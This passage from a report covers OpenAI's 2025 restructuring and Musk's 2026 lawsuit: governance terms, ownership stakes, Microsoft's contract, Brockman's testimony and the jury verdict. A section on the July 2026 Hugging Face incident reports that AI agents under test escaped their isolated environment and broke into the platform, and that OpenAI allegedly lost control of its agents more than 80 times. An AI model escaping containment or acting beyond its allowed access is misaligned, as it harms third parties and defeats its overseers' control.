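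Bonta and Jennings also required the company to have a majority of independent directors and to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, and senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI must keep its headquarters in California and publish the Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. That promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argued that it would have to be there to legally bind the company.

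### Who owns it, and what Microsoft gave up

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% belonged to current and former employees and other investors. Some reports of the 2026 trial swap the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages. OpenAI has since issued new shares, which diluted existing holders, but its ownership page still lists only the percentages at closing. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

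The Foundation received much more than early reports suggested. In January 2025 the press put its proposed stake at around $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

OpenAI also renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The companies said that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came sooner.

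The nonprofit's board thus lost its power to cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain called the end of that arrangement "a poignant loss", though it accepted that nonprofit control of AGI would be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public. OpenAI and Microsoft weakened the AGI clause again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of what its technology can do, up to a fixed total that Business Chief put at $38 billion.

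### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit exchanged its right to everything above the caps for a share of the whole company. To compare the two, suppose that the capped claims totalled $1 trillion and that OpenAI had to pay them first:

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
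| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount when the company is worth about 1.35 times the capped claims. Above that point, the nonprofit would have done better under the caps. The $1 trillion figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps and outsiders cannot calculate the real break-even point without them. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the 26% stake was worth more than an immediate payout under the caps only if the capped claims exceeded $370 billion.

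Even that comparison somewhat favors the new stake. A right to everything above a limit has value before the company reaches the limit, because the company may still grow. The example also leaves out a direct stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held in the old company. But if the caps really were due to rise by 20% a year, the old right was losing value.

To address the Foundation's loss of the upside, OpenAI gave it a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity", and the amount will grow with the price. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. In the $10 trillion example, the warrant would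 have to be worth $6.4 trillion, nearly two-thirds of the company, to make up the difference.

Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant would reward the Foundation for favouring speed when the public needed caution, which might bias the safety committee. The incentive is weaker if only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, as OpenAI's description suggests. But a director of the Foundation would still have a financial reason to want very fast growth. The nonprofit had a similar reason under the caps.

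The clearest benefit of the exchange is that the Foundation can spend money now. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that it had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, without giving a timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about half a percent of its stake, whereas American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets annually. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the Foundation will have spent very little of the money before AGI arrives.

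### Objections to the October terms

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. However, the board did use its power when it dismissed Altman in 2023, although it could not make the decision last. Kolter has since testified that the safety committee formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more information held up others. He said that nobody had resisted. His testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but outsiders do not know which models it delayed or for how long, so they cannot tell whether the delays ever hurt the business much.

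The overlap between the boards is a more serious problem. The Foundation's directors are supposed to dismiss company directors who neglect the mission, but most of them sit on both boards and would have to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors put the company first, the Class N shares would mainly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Wanting to prevent a takeover is compatible with wanting to protect the mission, but it would have given OpenAI's managers their own reason to accept nonprofit control in May.

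OpenAI's general reply is that its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The company did not respond when CalMatters (2025) asked what else would protect the Foundation's independence.

Even so, Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the safety committee's powers and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. It still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That seems fair. The attorneys general won a great deal compared with the December plan, but under the 2019 structure the mission came first in every decision and the nonprofit managed the whole business.

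Others wanted the deal undone, including Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, who said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The review was not hasty, as it lasted more than a year, but Toberoff was right that it did not settle the lawsuit. The California memorandum states that it does not affect other litigation. During the trial in May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to reopen the agreement given the new evidence. The coalition also wanted him to investigate alleged conflicts of interest, including Brockman's, in OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported.

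### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

The hardest test of the new safeguards came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

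Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The incident does not prove a breach, since people can make bad safety decisions without thinking about profit. But it exposes a practical weakness in the structure, because the committee's best-known power is to stop a release and these models did harm before release. The committee also oversees development, so it could have intervened earlier if it had known, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified at the trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

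Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint's opening pages do not mention the 2025 memorandum, but they raise some of the same issues. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised to give his office timely information about its operations.

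OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

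## Brockman's stake, his defence and the Musk trial

Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in April 2026, was about whether the founders had the right to build a business out of a charity, whereas Bonta is suing over how OpenAI runs that business. In Musk's case, Brockman stood to lose his job and his shares.

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, and his November complaint contained 26 claims. The judge postponed his antitrust claims to a later phase. On 24 April 2026, the Friday before jury selection, she also let him drop his fraud claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. That left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. In the main one, breach of charitable trust, Musk said he had given his $38 million on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source, and that the defendants had used the charity's assets for something else. He also alleged unjust enrichment,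 meaning that they had kept benefits at his expense without any right to them. Microsoft faced a related claim that it had knowingly helped with the breach.

Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, asked for five court orders and promised to seek nothing for himself. He wanted the court to:

- hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments on safety and open research
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the company
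- make the two men hand their equity and other personal gains to the charity
- make Microsoft and others return whatever they had gained at the charity's expense
- undo the conversion to a PBC.

An expert for Musk, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, which is about 3,500 times what he gave.

### Why the case went to trial

In October 2025, OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial, which a judge can do if the important facts are undisputed. OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue and no charitable trust to enforce. She refused on 15 January 2026 (ruling on FindLaw).

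Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument that Musk lacked standing because a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 only the attorney general could do so in California, but the courts have since allowed others to, including a donor who sued the UCLA Foundation over a surgery professorship it had failed to fill. OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his rights by donating through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money donors pay into them. She thought this made no difference, since Musk had advised the funds to give the money to OpenAI and they had done so.

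The harder issue was whether a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create one if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk testified that he had attached his two conditions, and Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury should hear the dispute. His written evidence was fairly thin. When Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Weeks later Altman described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit. The exchange shows what Musk cared about, but it does not amount to an agreement never to create a for-profit, and Musk himself wanted a for-profit two years later.

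Brockman's journal mattered mainly to the fraud claims. To prove fraud, Musk had to show that the defendants had knowingly misled him, and the journal's November 2017 entries were his best evidence of what Brockman knew. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). But the judge had decided only that a jury could read the entries that way. Once Musk dropped the fraud claims, the journal lost most of its legal importance, because a charity's trustees can breach a trust without lying to anyone. Musk's lawyers still used it at trial to argue that Brockman had been after money.

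Gonzalez Rogers also sent the claim against Microsoft to trial, partly because of a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

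### Brockman's testimony

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called Brockman to the stand on 4 May. Brockman agreed that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had invested no money to get it. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake was about 3.5% of the company and made him one of its largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

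Molo then turned to a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters dated the entry to August, but Gonzalez Rogers put it in September, when the founders were arguing over Musk's terms. The September date fits the rest of the entry, in which Brockman called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

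Brockman said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that he had ended up with thirty times as much, and got him to confirm that he owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit. Molo then asked whether he had given the nonprofit the other $29 billion. Brockman struggled to answer directly and finally conceded that he had not.

His main answer, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026), was that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission". The journal entry is compatible with that, since it puts freedom to choose before the economics. But he named a figure, which suggests he was thinking a good deal about money. That same month, he and Sutskever had also admitted to Musk that the prospect of a payout had affected how they negotiated.

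He also said that when he received the stake, in 2018, nothing suggested that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. The year is uncertain, because Altman had a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP by 31 August 2018 but OpenAI did not announce the partnership until March 2019. The founders may have agreed on the stake in 2018 and issued it in 2019. Either way, ChatGPT was more than three years away, and Brockman was right that the stake could easily have become worthless. But his interview with Fridman in April 2019 shows that he also thought it might become enormously valuable, and the partnership capped returns in case it did.

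Brockman told the court that Musk had stopped donating by 2017 and left the board a year later, and that Brockman and his colleagues had built OpenAI up "during all these years since Elon left". Musk's quarterly donations did stop in 2017, but Musk helped pay the rent until September 2020. The charity also gave the for-profit company a considerable head start by transferring all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property to it. Most of OpenAI's value came later. That weakens any claim that Musk's money produced the value, but it doesn't show how much should have gone to Brockman and how much to the charity he was supposed to be serving.

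When Molo asked whether $30 billion was consistent with a "duty to humanity", Brockman replied that OpenAI had created "the most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history". He put the nonprofit's stake at as much as $200 billion. This is a strong answer to the claim that the founders left the charity with nothing, but Molo's complaint was slightly different. He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, and such a museum could be very rich and still have lost its purpose.

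Brockman also testified that he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026). Taken literally, this is hard to fault, because his assurances of September 2017 and January 2018 were about what he wanted and would attempt, and his notes of 6 November 2017 show him deliberately avoiding a firmer promise. The fraud claim, which Musk had withdrawn, concerned whether Brockman misled him by saying so little.

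Molo also went through several deals between OpenAI and companies in which Brockman held an interest, and accused him of conflicts of interest. At one point Brockman said, "I still don't understand what I am being sued for."

### The argument from compute

In two interviews in 2026, Brockman defended OpenAI's changes of structure as necessary. In April he told the podcast The Knowledge Project that the computing power needed for AGI cost more than a nonprofit could raise, and that Musk, Altman and Sutskever had all agreed on this in 2017, according to Summify's automated summary, *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*. Asked in September whether he would structure OpenAI differently if he could start again, he replied, "I don't see any other way" for it to have reached its present position, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About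 Astra and Alignment*. He said that starting as a nonprofit, which had been Altman's idea, "made perfect sense" to him, and that no existing corporate structure fully captured the mission.

The first half of this is convincing. Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, about a hundred times what donors gave between 2016 and 2020, and nobody has suggested a plausible way of raising that much from gifts. The claim that there was no other way is much weaker, because Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it before OpenAI existed. OpenAI might have recruited fewer idealists that way, but it would not have had to explain later what had happened to a charity's assets.

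A need for capital is also a poor explanation of Brockman's own shares, because investors got theirs by paying for computers and Brockman paid nothing. The case for his stake has to rest on his work. OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers, who would probably not have accepted salaries alone while outside investors grew rich from what they built, so it had good reason to pay its staff partly in equity. A founder's work deserves something too, and Brockman's 3.5% is less than a third of the 11% that he and Sutskever had proposed for each of themselves in 2017.

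Unlike the founder of an ordinary start-up, Brockman also owed duties to a charity, and he chaired its board when OpenAI announced the partnership. A charity can pay its officers reasonably for their work. To judge whether this award was reasonable, one would want to know whether directors without stakes set it and what they compared it with. The 2019 announcement did not even disclose which directors held stakes. Brockman had told Fridman that employees and investors would do about as well as at "a pretty successful startup", and $30 billion for one person is very high by that standard.

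OpenAI had a legal reason as well as a financial one for weakening the nonprofit's control. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a new structure. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", the legal risk a charity runs when its activities enrich private individuals. OpenAI could also have reduced that risk by letting private individuals benefit less.

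### How high the cap was

The January ruling contains the best public figures on what OpenAI promised Microsoft:

| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The Economist had reported that the first investors' cap rose by 20% a year. The ruling confirms such a rise only for Microsoft's 2023 investment, but that was by far the largest of the three. If the increases compounded, the $60 billion limit would have reached about $179 billion by 2030.

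These terms count against the argument that OpenAI had to abolish the caps to raise money. It had raised $13 billion with the caps in place, and Microsoft accepted a lower multiple in 2021 and 2023 than in 2019. OpenAI can fairly answer that by 2024 it needed far more money, from investors who wanted ordinary shares. But removing the caps for people who already held stakes, including Brockman, did not itself raise any money. The best defence of doing so is that new investors would have disliked a company in which some holders had caps and others did not.

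Musk made the height of the cap central to the trial, perhaps by accident. He had testified that OpenAI was not breaking its agreement to remain a nonprofit as long as it capped investors' profits. When OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, raised this on 30 April, Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is." He said OpenAI was really a for-profit if the cap was "super high" (Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

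This was a large concession, because it meant a for-profit subsidiary was not in itself a breach. It left Musk with a narrower but more serious complaint. An OpenAI witness had put the partnership's total cap at "north of $250 billion", all of which investors and employees could collect before the nonprofit received the excess. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him only that investors were clear they "should never expect a profit". However, OpenAI announced the 100-times limit for first-round investors that same month, so Musk could have seen that the cap was high.

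### The verdict and the appeal

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. The nine jurors answered only the first question on the form, whether Musk had sued in time, and decided he had not. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

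The time limit for suing depended on the claim, although most reports mention only a three-year limit. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment (which had a two-year limit), and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later. Each period began when Musk discovered the alleged wrong or had reason to discover it.

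Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. His lawyers argued that this deal removed the profit caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). A cap that rises by 20% a year may eventually stop mattering, but it still limits profits, and OpenAI did not formally end the caps until 2025.

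There was strong evidence that Musk knew enough much earlier. Altman had sent him the term sheet for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. On the day of the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, almost a year before the earliest deadline, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk may not have known about the transfer of intellectual property or the full size of the caps, but these messages make it hard to believe that he had no reason to ask.

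OpenAI also argued that Musk was using the courts against a competitor. He had launched an AI company, xAI, in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI had rejected his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman to gauge interest in a settlement. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk allegedly replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". The jury never heard this, because the judge ruled that OpenAI's lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

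After the verdict, Savitt told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". That went well beyond the jury's decision, which did not consider whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Brockman and Altman had breached it, or whether Brockman was entitled to his shares. The verdict gives no more support to Musk's claims that he lost on a "calendar technicality" and that everyone knew his co-founders had stolen a charity. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion if Musk had won.

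Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Federal appeals usually have to wait until the trial judge has dealt with every claim, and parts of this case are still open. In July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, though Gonzalez Rogers had been sceptical of them (Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).
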